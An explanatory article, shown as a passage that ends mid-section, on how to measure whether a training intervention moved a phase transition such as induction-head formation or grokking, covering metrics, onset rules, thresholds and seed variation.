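# Measuring whether an intervention moved a phase transition in neural network training: onset, alignment and seeds

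## What it means to say that an intervention moved a transition

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. At each step, an algorithm called the optimizer takes a batch of examples and changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct next word, averaged over many words. Its unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals and test them afterwards. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples that were not used in training. The initial weights and the order of the data are random choices fixed by a number called the seed, so two runs that differ only in their seeds follow somewhat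 different loss and accuracy curves.

Average loss tends to fall smoothly during training, but some abilities and internal structures appear within a short part of a run. A transition is a stretch of training in which a chosen quantity changes much faster than before and after it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "phase transition" in a similarly broad sense and do not assume that behaviour and internal structure change together. They say transitions matter in practice because, if an ability can arrive with a little extra training, tests on earlier checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model.

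Many researchers now change something about training and report that a transition came earlier, later or not at all. Changing when a component forms can test whether its formation brought about an ability, whereas removing the component from a trained network tests only whether the network still needs it.

### Two standard transitions

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Their attention heads let each position in the text use information from earlier positions. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. After one "Mrs Dursley", for example, it makes "Dursley" more likely to follow a second "Mrs". The usual measure is the prefix-matching score, which is the average attention a head gives, on a repeated random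 sequence, to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) analysed 34 transformers during training and found that induction heads form abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models began to benefit much more from long contexts. The loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, so the typical probability of the correct token became about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. The overall loss curve also has a small bump in this window. Models with a single layer show none of these changes, because an induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer to record which token came before each position.

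Grokking is generalization to held-out data that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported it in small transformers that learned to fill in tables of operations. Some of these tables were for modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, as hours do on a clock. A network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 had nearly mastered that half before step 1,000. It needed close to a million steps to do as well on the other half, and showed very little improvement there in the first 100,000. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found the same pattern for addition modulo 113 across five seeds, with generalization after around 10,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which in their set-up is one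 step.

Results from one of these settings may not carry over to the other. Grokking experiments use tiny datasets, many passes over the same examples and often strong weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero). Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that their quantitative conclusions hold for training large language models.

### Kinds of intervention

An intervention study compares a control run with an intervened run, and the two are meant to differ only in one deliberate change. That change can be to any of the following:

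- **Data.** Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the share of training passages in which a pair of adjacent tokens occurs more than once.
- **Loss weighting.** Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a language model with a billion parameters under a scheme named HAPAX, which ignores the loss on every token that an induction head could have copied from the context.
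- **Architecture.** Olsson and colleagues let each head blend information about the previous token into the current one, which makes induction possible in a single layer.
- **Optimizer.** *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025) compares the newer optimizer Muon with the standard AdamW and gives mean grokking epochs of 102.89 and 153.09.
- **Clamped activations.** Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, supplied parts of the computation ready-made throughout training, so that a small transformer on a synthetic task had to learn only the rest.

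It is hard for an intervention to change only one thing. HAPAX removes 31.7% of the tokens from the loss, so a weaker tendency to copy might just reflect less training signal. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained another model with the same number of positions masked at random. At step 5,000, this model completed repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the control and 13.3% for HAPAX. Accuracy evidently depends on which tokens are masked and hardly at all on how many.

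### The claim in symbols

Each run yields a curve m(t), the value of one chosen quantity at each checkpoint t. An onset rule turns the whole curve into a single onset time T, for instance the first checkpoint at which m exceeds a threshold. Let T₀(s) be the onset time of the control run with seed s, and T₁(s) that of the intervened run with the same seed. Other seeds would have given other values, so T₀ and T₁ each have a distribution, and the effect of the intervention is a contrast between the two:

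effect = θ(distribution of T₁) − θ(distribution of T₀)

The symbol θ stands for a summary such as the mean or the median. Some studies report a ratio instead of a difference.

The choice of summary can change the sign of the answer. Take three seeds with these invented onset times:

| Seed | Control run | Intervened run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 9,500 | +5,500 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 7,000 | −1,000 |
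| 3 | 9,000 | 8,500 | −500 |

The median onset rises from 8,000 to 8,500 steps, a delay of 500. The mean rises from 7,000 to about 8,333, a delay of about 1,333. But in two of the three seeds the transition came earlier, and the median of the paired differences is an advance of 500. All three figures are correct and measure different things. A censored run, one that ends before its transition appears, gives only a lower bound on T, so calculating the mean requires an additional convention.

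### What "delayed by 1,000 steps" leaves out

A claim that an intervention delayed the transition by 1,000 steps is incomplete unless it specifies which quantity the researchers tracked. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm their network uses for modular addition and used it to build progress measures, which are computed from a network's internals or partial outputs and track how far a mechanism has formed. In their main run, the mechanism started to form at about epoch 1,400, but the loss on held-out data did not start to drop until about epoch 9,400. An intervention that affected only the last phase of this process would delay the second event but not the first.

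The onset rule is also missing. Some researchers define onset as the first time the curve crosses a threshold, while others require it to stay above the threshold for a stated period. According to *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026), a comparison of grokking speed can reverse when the measure takes stability into account instead of using the first crossing. The difference matters in practice, since the fastest AdamW configuration in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) was unusable. Three of five seeds never reached a sustained accuracy of 95%, and all five ended near chance.

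Whether an intervention made a transition earlier or later may depend on whether time is measured in steps or tokens. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula in which the number of steps before induction heads emerge is proportional to B^−0.37 × C^−0.62, where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is their length in tokens. By this formula, doubling the batch size makes induction heads emerge after about 23% fewer steps, but because each step now uses twice as many tokens, they emerge after about 55% more tokens.

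*Post-Grokking Collapse* also compares Muon with an AdamW reference over five seeds. Muon reached sustained generalization between steps 5,300 and 5,400, and AdamW between steps 4,000 and 11,700. The medians, 5,400 and 8,300, show a clear advantage for Muon, but a researcher with one run per optimizer could have found Muon ahead by as much as 6,400 steps or behind by as much as 1,400. The population of runs is defined by their settings as well as their seeds. Averaged over the successful runs of a wider sweep, the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing was 30,100 steps for AdamW and 12,544 for Muon, a ratio of 2.4, compared with about 1.5 for the five-seed medians.

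Power and colleagues come close to a complete statement in their work on how the amount of training data affects grokking. The quantity is held-out accuracy, the rule is the first time it reaches 99%, the axis is optimization steps, and the summary is the median over seven seeds, so a reader who doubts the result knows what to recompute. On a task about combining permutations, when 25 to 30% of the table was available for training, each 1% reduction in the training data raised that median by 40 to 50%.

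### Moved, stretched, weakened or abolished

Even a complete statement about T leaves open what happened to the curve. Many transitions look roughly like an S, which a logistic function describes:

m(t) = b + A / (1 + exp(−(t − τ)/w))

Here b is the level before the transition, A is the height of the rise, τ is its midpoint and w sets its width. An intervention moved the transition if it changed τ, and stretched it if it increased w. It weakened the transition if it reduced A, and abolished it if no rapid rise remains.

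A single onset time cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose the control curve has b = 0, A = 1, τ = 5,000 and w = 200, and onset is defined as the first crossing of 0.8, which occurs at about step 5,277. Changing only one parameter can delay the onset by 1,000 steps, whether τ is raised to 6,000, w is widened to about 921, or A is lowered to about 0.801. If A is instead lowered to 0.79, the curve never reaches the threshold and no onset is recorded, although the curves for A = 0.801 and A = 0.79 would look almost identical on a plot.

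Real interventions produce all of these outcomes, often in combination. Aoyama and colleagues call a change in onset "shifting" and a change in slope "slanting". In their language models, smaller batches shifted the rise in prefix-matching score to later steps with no clear effect on its slope, while larger batches also left weaker induction heads at the end of training. Raising the share of passages with repeated token pairs made the rise steeper. The paper reports no shift in that case, but the evidence is thin. The rank correlation between repetition and onset was −0.64, which was not statistically significant with only a handful of configurations. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads did not form.

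"Abolished" is the hardest of the four words to use correctly, because an abrupt change can disappear while learning continues. When Singh and colleagues supplied the first layer's computation ready-made, the rapid drop in loss became sharper and lasted about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything needed to find the matching token, leaving only the copying to be learned, the loss fell along a smooth exponential with no transition. Şahin and colleagues also describe the characteristic phase change as absent under HAPAX. Their control model had 12 of 128 heads with prefix-matching scores above 80%, and the HAPAX model had one. That head emerged gradually over 1,800 steps, so "weakened and stretched" would describe the curve more exactly.

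The length of the run matters too. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization, and their main runs lasted 40,000 epochs. Power and colleagues trained a network without weight decay that did generalize, but only after close to a million steps. The two set-ups differ in task, depth and amount of data, so the results do not contradict each other. But if Power and colleagues had stopped that run at 100,000 steps, their usual budget, they would have seen almost no generalization and might reasonably have concluded that the network would never generalize.

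## Choosing what to measure: loss, accuracy or an internal progress measure

An onset time is computed from a curve m(t), so an intervention study must first choose m. Researchers mostly track the loss, the accuracy on some task, or a quantity computed from the network's internals. These measures can give different onset times for the same transition.

### Total loss

The loss of a language model is an average over tokens, and different tokens call on different skills. If f_k is the share of tokens of type k, and L_k(t) is the mean loss on them at checkpoint t, then

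L(t) = Σ_k f_k · L_k(t)

If a skill affects only one token in a thousand and lowers the loss on those tokens by 1 nat, the average loss falls by 0.001 nats, which is too small to see on an ordinary training curve. Olsson and colleagues note that learning arithmetic, for example, would make only a microscopic difference to the loss curve. Induction is unusual in that it affects enough tokens to leave a visible bump.

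The bump is still an average over tokens, some of which improve while others get worse. Olsson and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. During the transition, the loss fell sharply on the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It rose on the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Suppose that helpful repetitions make up 10% of tokens and improve by 1 nat, while misleading ones make up 5% and get worse by 0.4 nats. The average loss then falls by only 0.08 nats. A change to the data that altered this mix would change the size of the bump, even if the heads formed at the same step.

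The in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, removes much of the averaging, but it can rise even when the model uses long contexts no better. For example, if an intervention raises the loss at the 50th token by 0.2 nats and leaves the loss at the 500th unchanged, the score rises by 0.2. Researchers who report the score should therefore also report the two losses.

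Loss can date a transition well if the skill accounts for a large part of the loss. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds on a synthetic language with a lot of repetition. He looked for the training-loss threshold that best predicted when each model would learn to copy repeated sequences. The best threshold, chosen with the emergence times already known, put the 30 runs in almost the right order (a rank correlation of 0.977). The loss crossed this threshold a median of 50 steps before copying emerged, so the crossing mostly registered the transition as it happened.

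### Accuracy

Accuracy changes only when the right answer becomes the model's top answer. Earlier changes, such as a rise in the probability of the right answer from 0.1% to 30%, may not affect it.

The effect is stronger when an answer has several parts. Suppose an answer has five tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and its errors are independent. The share of answers that match exactly is then p⁵:

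| Accuracy per token | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% |
| 0.70 | 17% |
| 0.80 | 33% |
| 0.87 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 77% |

If an answer has five tokens and errors are independent across them, exact match reaches 50% only when accuracy per token reaches 0.5^(1/5), or about 0.87. If accuracy per token rises linearly from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps, it passes 50% at step 5,000, and exact match passes 50% at about step 8,706. Suppose an intervention halves the rate of learning once accuracy per token has reached 0.8. With onset defined as passing 50%, the intervention delays onset by about 700 steps when measured by exact match, but has no effect on onset when measured by accuracy per token.

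Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this kind of argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many of the sudden jumps in ability reported as models get larger come from nonlinear metrics such as accuracy, and that the same models improve smoothly on a metric that gives partial credit. They compared models of different sizes, but the same algebra applies to checkpoints within one run.

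A smoother metric is not always a better one. Token edit distance counts how many tokens someone would have to change to turn the model's answer into the right one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where a model that answers 2724 is one edit away from the right answer but wrong by 7,000. On a word-unscrambling task, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that edit distance improved steadily with scale and then flattened, and that it correlated poorly with exact match. A smooth metric like this may therefore measure something other than the ability to solve the task.

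Metrics based on probabilities can also mislead. The Brier score is the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On four-option questions whose answers are evenly spread, a model that always gives option A 100% scores 1.5 on average and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses a similar comparison to argue that a metric for multiple-choice questions should reflect whether the model can tell right options from wrong ones.

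Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), whose claims Schaeffer and colleagues disputed, had already tested three text-generation tasks with several partial-credit metrics and found abrupt improvement on all of them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks for simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. A jump that appears in several measures is less likely to be an artefact of one metric, though this agreement does not identify the mechanism.

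### Four measures of induction

An induction head attends to the right earlier token and makes that token more likely, and researchers can measure these two effects separately. They can also test how well the whole model completes a repeated sequence. Aoyama and colleagues compared four such measures, all on a random sequence x of n tokens that the model reads twice in a row, with n = 50 where the context is long enough.

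The prefix-matching score covers the first property. For a position i in the second copy, the same token stood at position i − n, and the token after it at i − n + 1. Writing α_h(i, j) for the attention that head h pays from position i to position j, the score is

PS(h) = (1/n) · Σ α_h(i, i − n + 1), summed over i = n + 1, …, 2n

A head's attention weights from any position sum to 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. With n = 50, a head that spread its attention evenly over the text so far would score about 0.014.

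Logit attribution covers the second property. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to every token in its vocabulary before it turns them into probabilities. A head adds to them through

C_h = (o_h · W_O) · U

where o_h is the head's output, W_O is the output matrix of its attention layer, and U is the matrix that turns the model's internal state into logits. Aoyama and colleagues centre these contributions, keep the positive ones, and compare the amount that goes to the correct next token with the amount that goes to the other tokens in the sequence. The measure covers only the direct path from the head to the logits, and leaves out whatever the head contributes through later layers.

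Associative recall is the model's success at completing the second copy. It has two versions:

accuracy = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(x_<i) = x_i]

mean rank = (1/n) · Σ rank(x_i ; f(x_<i))

Both sums run over the second copy. f(x_<i) is the model's prediction from all the tokens before position i. The bracket in the first formula equals 1 if the top prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The rank in the second formula is the correct token's place in the model's ordering of the vocabulary.

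In a language model with 125 million parameters, all four curves changed abruptly at around the same time, but recall accuracy rose slightly later than the other three. It lagged because the correct token can climb from last place among 50,257 to second and still be scored as a miss. The length of the lag is less certain because Aoyama and colleagues saved a checkpoint only every 10 million tokens in that part of training. The formula they fitted to emergence points predicts that induction heads in this configuration form after about 21 million tokens.

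For one intervention, the result depends on the choice of measure. A model trained with batches of 512 sequences seems to fail at the task when judged by recall accuracy, but the mean rank of the correct token improves abruptly. The model therefore did go through a transition, though it did not rank the correct token first often enough for accuracy to show it.

Mean rank has the opposite fault, because it can improve without any induction head. A model that had learned only that words in a text tend to recur could rank all 50 tokens of the test sequence above all others. Its mean rank would then drop from about 25,000 (chance) to about 25. Edelman and colleagues found that transformers on a synthetic task pass through a stage in which they only count the symbols in the context.

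The two measures of induction heads, prefix matching and logit attribution, can also disagree. Aoyama and colleagues also trained models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token recurs and how reliably the same token follows it again. In one set of experiments, they drew each token independently of the one before and then imposed a very high rate of repetition. The resulting models had low prefix-matching scores but high logit attribution and good recall. Judged by prefix matching, induction heads never formed, even though the models did what induction heads are supposed to do. Aoyama and colleagues do not know why, and suggest that these heads may work by a different mechanism.

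### Measures built from a known algorithm

An internal measure assumes a particular mechanism, and researchers can test that assumption best when they know the whole algorithm. The classic case is the work of Nanda and colleagues on addition modulo 113. Their network turns each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies, w_k = 2πk/113, and combines them with trigonometric identities. Its logit for a candidate answer c is approximately

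Σ_k α_k · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

where α_k is the weight of each frequency. Every cosine in the sum peaks when c is the correct answer, and for other values of c they largely cancel. The main network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Nanda and colleagues built two progress measures on this. To compute restricted loss, they rewrite the network's logits as a sum of waves in a and b and keep only a constant and the 20 terms for the five key frequencies. This loss falls when the general algorithm can do the task by itself. To compute excluded loss, they remove only the key frequencies and measure the loss on the training data. This loss rises when the network stops relying on memorized answers, because the memorized solution is spread over all frequencies and still works without those five.

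While the ordinary curves were still flat, excluded loss rose and restricted loss started to fall. These changes took place over the 8,000 epochs before the loss on held-out data began to drop. Held-out loss then dropped until about epoch 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution. A researcher with only the accuracy curve would have dated the transition to this clean-up and missed the earlier formation of the general solution.

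These measures are hard to use in an intervention study. The key frequencies come from the finished network, so nobody can compute restricted loss until the run is over. An intervened run may learn different frequencies, and testing it with the control's frequencies would make it look like a failure. If it never generalizes, it may have no key frequencies. The measures also apply only to modular addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on how networks learn other mathematical operations, describes Fourier transforms as elegant but specific to that task. No comparable description exists for most abilities of a language model.

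### Precursors

The previous-token head that induction relies on can form well before induction does. Howe measured its formation with a previous-token score, which is how much attention the best early-layer head gives to the token just before. He applied it to public checkpoints of the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families of language models.

In Pythia, after 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score had reached 0.37, about ten times its starting level, while the prefix-matching score was 0.019, close to chance. By the next checkpoint examined, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the prefix-matching score had risen to 0.93. The comparison for the OLMo families used the previous-token score, with a threshold of 0.10, and a behavioural measure of copying on repeated random sequences, with a threshold of 2 nats. Both thresholds were set in advance. At 8 billion tokens, OLMo had passed only the previous-token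 threshold, with a previous-token score of 0.43 and a copying score of 0.71 nats. The same was true of OLMo-2 at 1 billion tokens, with scores of 0.22 and −0.14 nats. Copying passed its threshold by 12 billion tokens in OLMo and by 21 billion in OLMo-2, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show exactly when.

In his own 30 runs, the previous-token score crossed 0.10 a median of 975 steps before copying emerged, and the runs in which it crossed early also learned to copy early. These are tiny models trained on synthetic text, and the work is by a single author, but the order of events agrees with the public checkpoints and with Olsson and colleagues' analysis of the circuit.

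A precursor can appear even when the transition it usually precedes never follows. Howe also built a "trap language" in which attending to the previous token is useful for reasons unrelated to induction. He trained ten models that could not learn induction, and the previous-token score crossed the threshold in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400. An intervention that makes attending to the previous token useful in some new way could therefore make the precursor appear thousands of steps earlier without speeding up induction. Howe removed all ten false alarms by also requiring early signs of copying at the same checkpoint.

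More general measures assume less about the mechanism but are harder to interpret. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, computed a participation ratio for each head, which is roughly the number of independent directions that the head's output uses. In the strongest induction head of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. The head was still far from Xu's threshold for an induction head at 1.07 billion tokens, but had passed it by the study's next checkpoint, at 6.3 billion. Because the ratio also rises in heads that later do other things, by itself it can show when a head starts to specialize, but not which function the head will take on.

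Xu found that the heads that first performed induction overlapped by only about a third with those that performed it at the end of training. In OLMoE, a model that activates only some of its weights for each token, the two strongest early induction heads later lost the induction pattern almost completely. Researchers who choose heads from the final checkpoint and trace them backwards can therefore date the transition too late. Scoring every head at every checkpoint is safer.

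### Two transitions in attention

Even "the attention transition" can refer to two different events, the formation of induction heads or the formation of attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. According to Xu, people sometimes treat the two as one event, the emergence of attention patterns during training. He dated both in three models with about a billion active parameters each. He dated induction to the first checkpoint with at least three heads that attended to the right token at least 50 times as strongly as a uniform baseline, and sinks to the first checkpoint at which half of all heads were sinks.

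| Model | Induction heads | Half of heads are sinks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion tokens | 264 billion tokens | 11.5 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion tokens | 419 billion tokens | 21 |
| Pythia 1B | about 6 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens | about 50 |

Xu's main claim, that the two transitions are 10 to 20 times apart in tokens, covers only the first two models. In Pythia, 10% of heads were already sinks at the checkpoint where induction first met the criterion. He examined no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, so which transition began first is unknown.

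The size of the gap depends on the milestone, which here is 50% of heads becoming sinks. With a 10% milestone, the ratio for OLMo is still 11.5, because its sinks went from 7% to 70% of heads between two neighbouring checkpoints. In OLMoE, the share grew gradually and reached 10% by 41 billion tokens, so the ratio is only about 2. The evidence that sinks come later is good for both models, but "an order of magnitude later" holds for OLMoE only with the 50% milestone. An overall statistic of attention, such as how concentrated it is, may mostly follow the sinks, so an intervention could move that statistic without changing when induction heads form.

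### When the intervention acts on the measure

Any study of training can choose a poor measure, but in an intervention study the intervention may also change the measured value directly. The curve then moves even if the network has learned the same things at the same time.

Suppose researchers try to delay induction heads by adding λ · PS to the loss, where PS is the prefix-matching score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The score will fall because training now directly penalizes it, but the network may go on copying by other means. For example, three heads with scores of 0.3 might together do the copying that one head with a score of 0.9 would have done, and a plot of the highest-scoring head would show a steep decline. The low score therefore confirms that the penalty reduced PS, but it is not evidence that the penalty delayed induction.

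Reweighting the training loss can change the measured onset even if the network is the same. The HAPAX scheme, for example, leaves copyable tokens out of the average. Suppose 30% of tokens are copyable with a mean loss of 1 nat, and the rest have a mean loss of 3.5. The same network then has an ordinary loss of 2.75 and a HAPAX loss of 3.5. If onset is the step at which the training loss falls below 3, the control run has passed it and the intervened run has not. Researchers can avoid this by computing the ordinary loss on the same held-out text for both runs.

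**An architecture in which the score means something else.** The architecture that Olsson and colleagues used to make induction possible in one layer changes a head's keys, the vectors by which other positions find a token. For head h and position j, the new key is

σ(α_h) · k_j + (1 − σ(α_h)) · k_(j−1)

where k_j is the ordinary key at position j, and σ(α_h) is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. Each key can now contain information about the previous token without any help from an earlier head. A researcher who dated induction by the previous-token score might conclude that this architecture delays it or prevents it. Olsson and colleagues tracked the in-context learning score, and found that the improvement came earlier in models with two or more layers and appeared for the first time in a model with one.

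A fixed threshold can mislead when the test changes with the setting. When Aoyama and colleagues varied the context length, they had to shorten the test sequence for the smallest models. With a context of 16 tokens, n is 8, and evenly spread attention scores about 0.083 instead of 0.014, so heads in an untrained network would pass a fixed threshold of 0.05 and count as induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues avoid this by calculating the score for random attention in each case. To compare final loss, they fed the text to every model in chunks of 64 tokens, so that models with longer contexts had no advantage.

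Howe ran into the problem twice in his work on grokking. In unmodified runs, the overall size of the weights predicted well when a network would generalize. Some of his interventions held that size fixed, and on those runs the median warning time fell to zero. A second measure, based on the spectrum of the network's internal activity, at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. When he repeated the test on new runs, he found that it had mostly been detecting whether a run had received the intervention.

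The remedy is to report at least one measure that the intervention does not touch by construction. Researchers can often check a measure by applying the intervention to a finished checkpoint, without further training, and computing the measure again. If the result changes, the measure is contaminated, because the network has not learned anything in between. This check detects a reweighted loss or a shortened test sequence, but not a penalty, which affects the score only through training. Researchers therefore also need to check whether any term they added to the loss contains the measured quantity. For induction, recall on a fixed set of random sequences usually passes both checks. Şahin and colleagues used a test of this kind when they compared HAPAX with its controls.

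### When mechanism and behaviour move by different amounts

A study with both an internal and a behavioural measure will often find that they moved by different numbers of steps, which can happen even if the intervention changed the timing of both by the same factor. Suppose a precursor forms at step 5,000 and copying emerges at step 6,000 in the control run, and an intervention makes all learning half as fast. The precursor then forms at step 10,000 and copying emerges at step 12,000. The delays are 5,000 and 6,000 steps, but both events take twice as long.

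When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between the precursor and copying became 2.27 times as long. But across 80 runs with various settings, the precursor came at a fairly steady fraction of the time to copying, with a median of 0.84 and a range from 0.74 to 0.90. Researchers should therefore compare ratios as well as differences before concluding that an intervention acted on one specific stage.

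If an intervention delays the change in behaviour but leaves the internal mechanism on schedule, it acted on a later stage. For example, suppose a change to the network of Nanda and colleagues moves the drop in held-out loss from epoch 9,400 to 12,400, while excluded loss still begins to rise at epoch 1,400. The change might have slowed the general algorithm's completion or the removal of the memorized solution, but it did not delay the algorithm's start. Restricted loss can help show which was slowed. If it falls on its original schedule, the delay is probably in the removal.

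In the reverse case, the behaviour appears on time but the internal measure rises late or not at all. The network may have learned another mechanism, the score may be missing a changed form of the usual mechanism, or the behaviour may never have depended on the usual mechanism. Researchers can narrow this down by disabling the highest-scoring heads in both trained networks. If that destroys recall in the control but not in the intervened network, the intervened network copies in a way the score does not register. If recall survives in both, the score was probably tracking the wrong mechanism.

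## Rules that turn a curve into an onset time

Onset rules, like measures, can disagree: they give different times for the same curve, even without any noise. Take a logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1, with its midpoint at step 5,000 and a width w of 200, in a run of 10,000 steps:

| Onset rule | Onset time |
|---|---|
| First knot of a piecewise-linear fit | about 4,480 |
| Steepest slope | 5,000 |
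| Midpoint of a fitted S-curve | 5,000 |
| First crossing of 95% | 5,589 |
| First crossing of 99% | 5,919 |

The earliest and latest onset times are more than 1,400 steps apart. This gap doesn't matter if the intervention only shifts the curve earlier or later and researchers apply the same rule to both runs, because every onset time then shifts by the same amount. But curves also differ in how noisy they are, where they level off and whether they fall back, and these differences affect some rules more than others.

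### First and sustained crossings

The simplest rule takes the first checkpoint at which the measure reaches a threshold c:

T = min { t : m(t) ≥ c }

It assumes that reaching c means the same thing in both runs, and that a curve which reaches c will stay there.

Noise makes the first crossing too early. Suppose a network's true accuracy has levelled off at 93%, each evaluation has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the threshold is 95%. Each evaluation has a 2.3% chance of reaching the threshold. The chance that at least one reaches it is about 50% after 30 evaluations and about 90% after 100. An intervention can therefore seem to speed up the transition when it only makes accuracy noisier, or when one run is evaluated more often than the other.

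Smoothing reduces this risk but adds a delay. If accuracy rises steadily, its average over the last 500 steps crosses the threshold about 250 steps late. The delay cancels out when comparing two curves if both rise steadily and are smoothed in the same way. The first crossing does not change if the curve later falls below the threshold.

A sustained crossing requires the measure to stay above the threshold for k evaluations in a row:

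T = min { tᵢ : m(tⱼ) ≥ c for every j from i to i + k − 1 }

A stricter version of the rule requires accuracy to stay above the threshold until the end of the run, not just for k consecutive evaluations. Both versions prevent a single chance high evaluation from setting the onset, but a single low one can delay it. The delay is usually short with k = 3. Under the stricter version, one dip near the end of a 20,000-step run can move the onset from step 2,000 to almost step 20,000. Longer runs have more chances to dip, so the control and intervened runs must be equally long. Smoothing can hide dips, since one evaluation at 70% among nine at 99% still gives an average of 96.1%.

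The two versions of the crossing rule can give onset times that differ by a factor of ten. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, trained small transformers on 50 sequences of brackets to predict the nesting depth at each position. At the highest learning rate, 0.01, test accuracy crossed 98% 80 to 87 times. One run first reached 98% at step 900 but did not hold it for three evaluations until step 11,900.

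That one run can reverse the apparent effect of the learning rate. Under the sustained rule Xu uses, the mean onset over three seeds is about 6,200 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 4,900 at 0.001, so the higher rate looks slower. Replacing that run's onset of 11,900 with 900 lowers the first mean to about 2,500, and the higher rate looks faster. A full recalculation would also need the first crossings of the other five runs.

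Researchers face the same choice when they date a warning sign that precedes a transition. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) measured how badly a linear model reconstructs recent changes in a network's output probabilities, and raised an alarm when this error rose far enough above its baseline. When a single reading at five times the baseline was enough to trigger the alarm, it went off in all five runs that grokked, but also in 11 of the 12 that did not. When they required two consecutive readings at ten times the baseline, false alarms fell to 6 of 12, but the alarm missed one of the five grokking runs. The median warning time also fell, from 1,774 steps to 1,068. The second rule raised both the threshold and the required duration, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

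### Which threshold?

Grokking papers from 2026 differ on how accurate a network must be to count as having generalized. Wang and colleagues use the first time accuracy crosses 99%. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measures the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, with a different threshold for each.

| Study | Accuracy on held-out data | Required duration |
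|---|---|---|
| *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* | at least 95% | one evaluation, and separately the rest of the run |
| Xu | at least 98% | three evaluations in a row |
| Wang and colleagues | 99% | one evaluation |
| Song and Ye | 98%, compared with 99% on training data | one evaluation |

For addition modulo 97 with 60% of the table held out, a network with 95% accuracy on the held-out sums gets about 280 of the 5,645 wrong, while one with 99% accuracy gets about 56 wrong. Some networks take a long time to fix those last errors. Song and Ye chose the lower threshold for held-out data because some of their runs stayed above 98% for many epochs before matching the training accuracy, and they did not want to count those runs as grokking.

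Suppose a run reaches 98% accuracy on held-out data at epoch 95, 99% on training data at epoch 100, and 99% on held-out data at epoch 300. Under the thresholds Song and Ye use for the delay, this network generalized immediately. With a 99% threshold for both accuracies, it grokked after a 200-epoch delay. Both choices are defensible, but they would give different totals in a study that counts how many runs grok.

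How researchers score accuracy can matter more than the threshold. Song and Ye trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. They scored training accuracy during each epoch, with dropout on and the weights still changing, and held-out accuracy after the epoch, with dropout off. On datasets with random labels, scoring training accuracy after the epoch without dropout cut the time to reach 99% by a factor of two to fourteen. The same change in their grokking runs would probably lengthen the measured delay, because training accuracy would reach its threshold earlier. The size of the increase is unknown because those networks learned arithmetic rather than random labels.

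### An optimizer that is faster under one rule and slower under another

*The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* reports the reversal in one-layer transformers trained with different versions of the Muon optimizer on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97.

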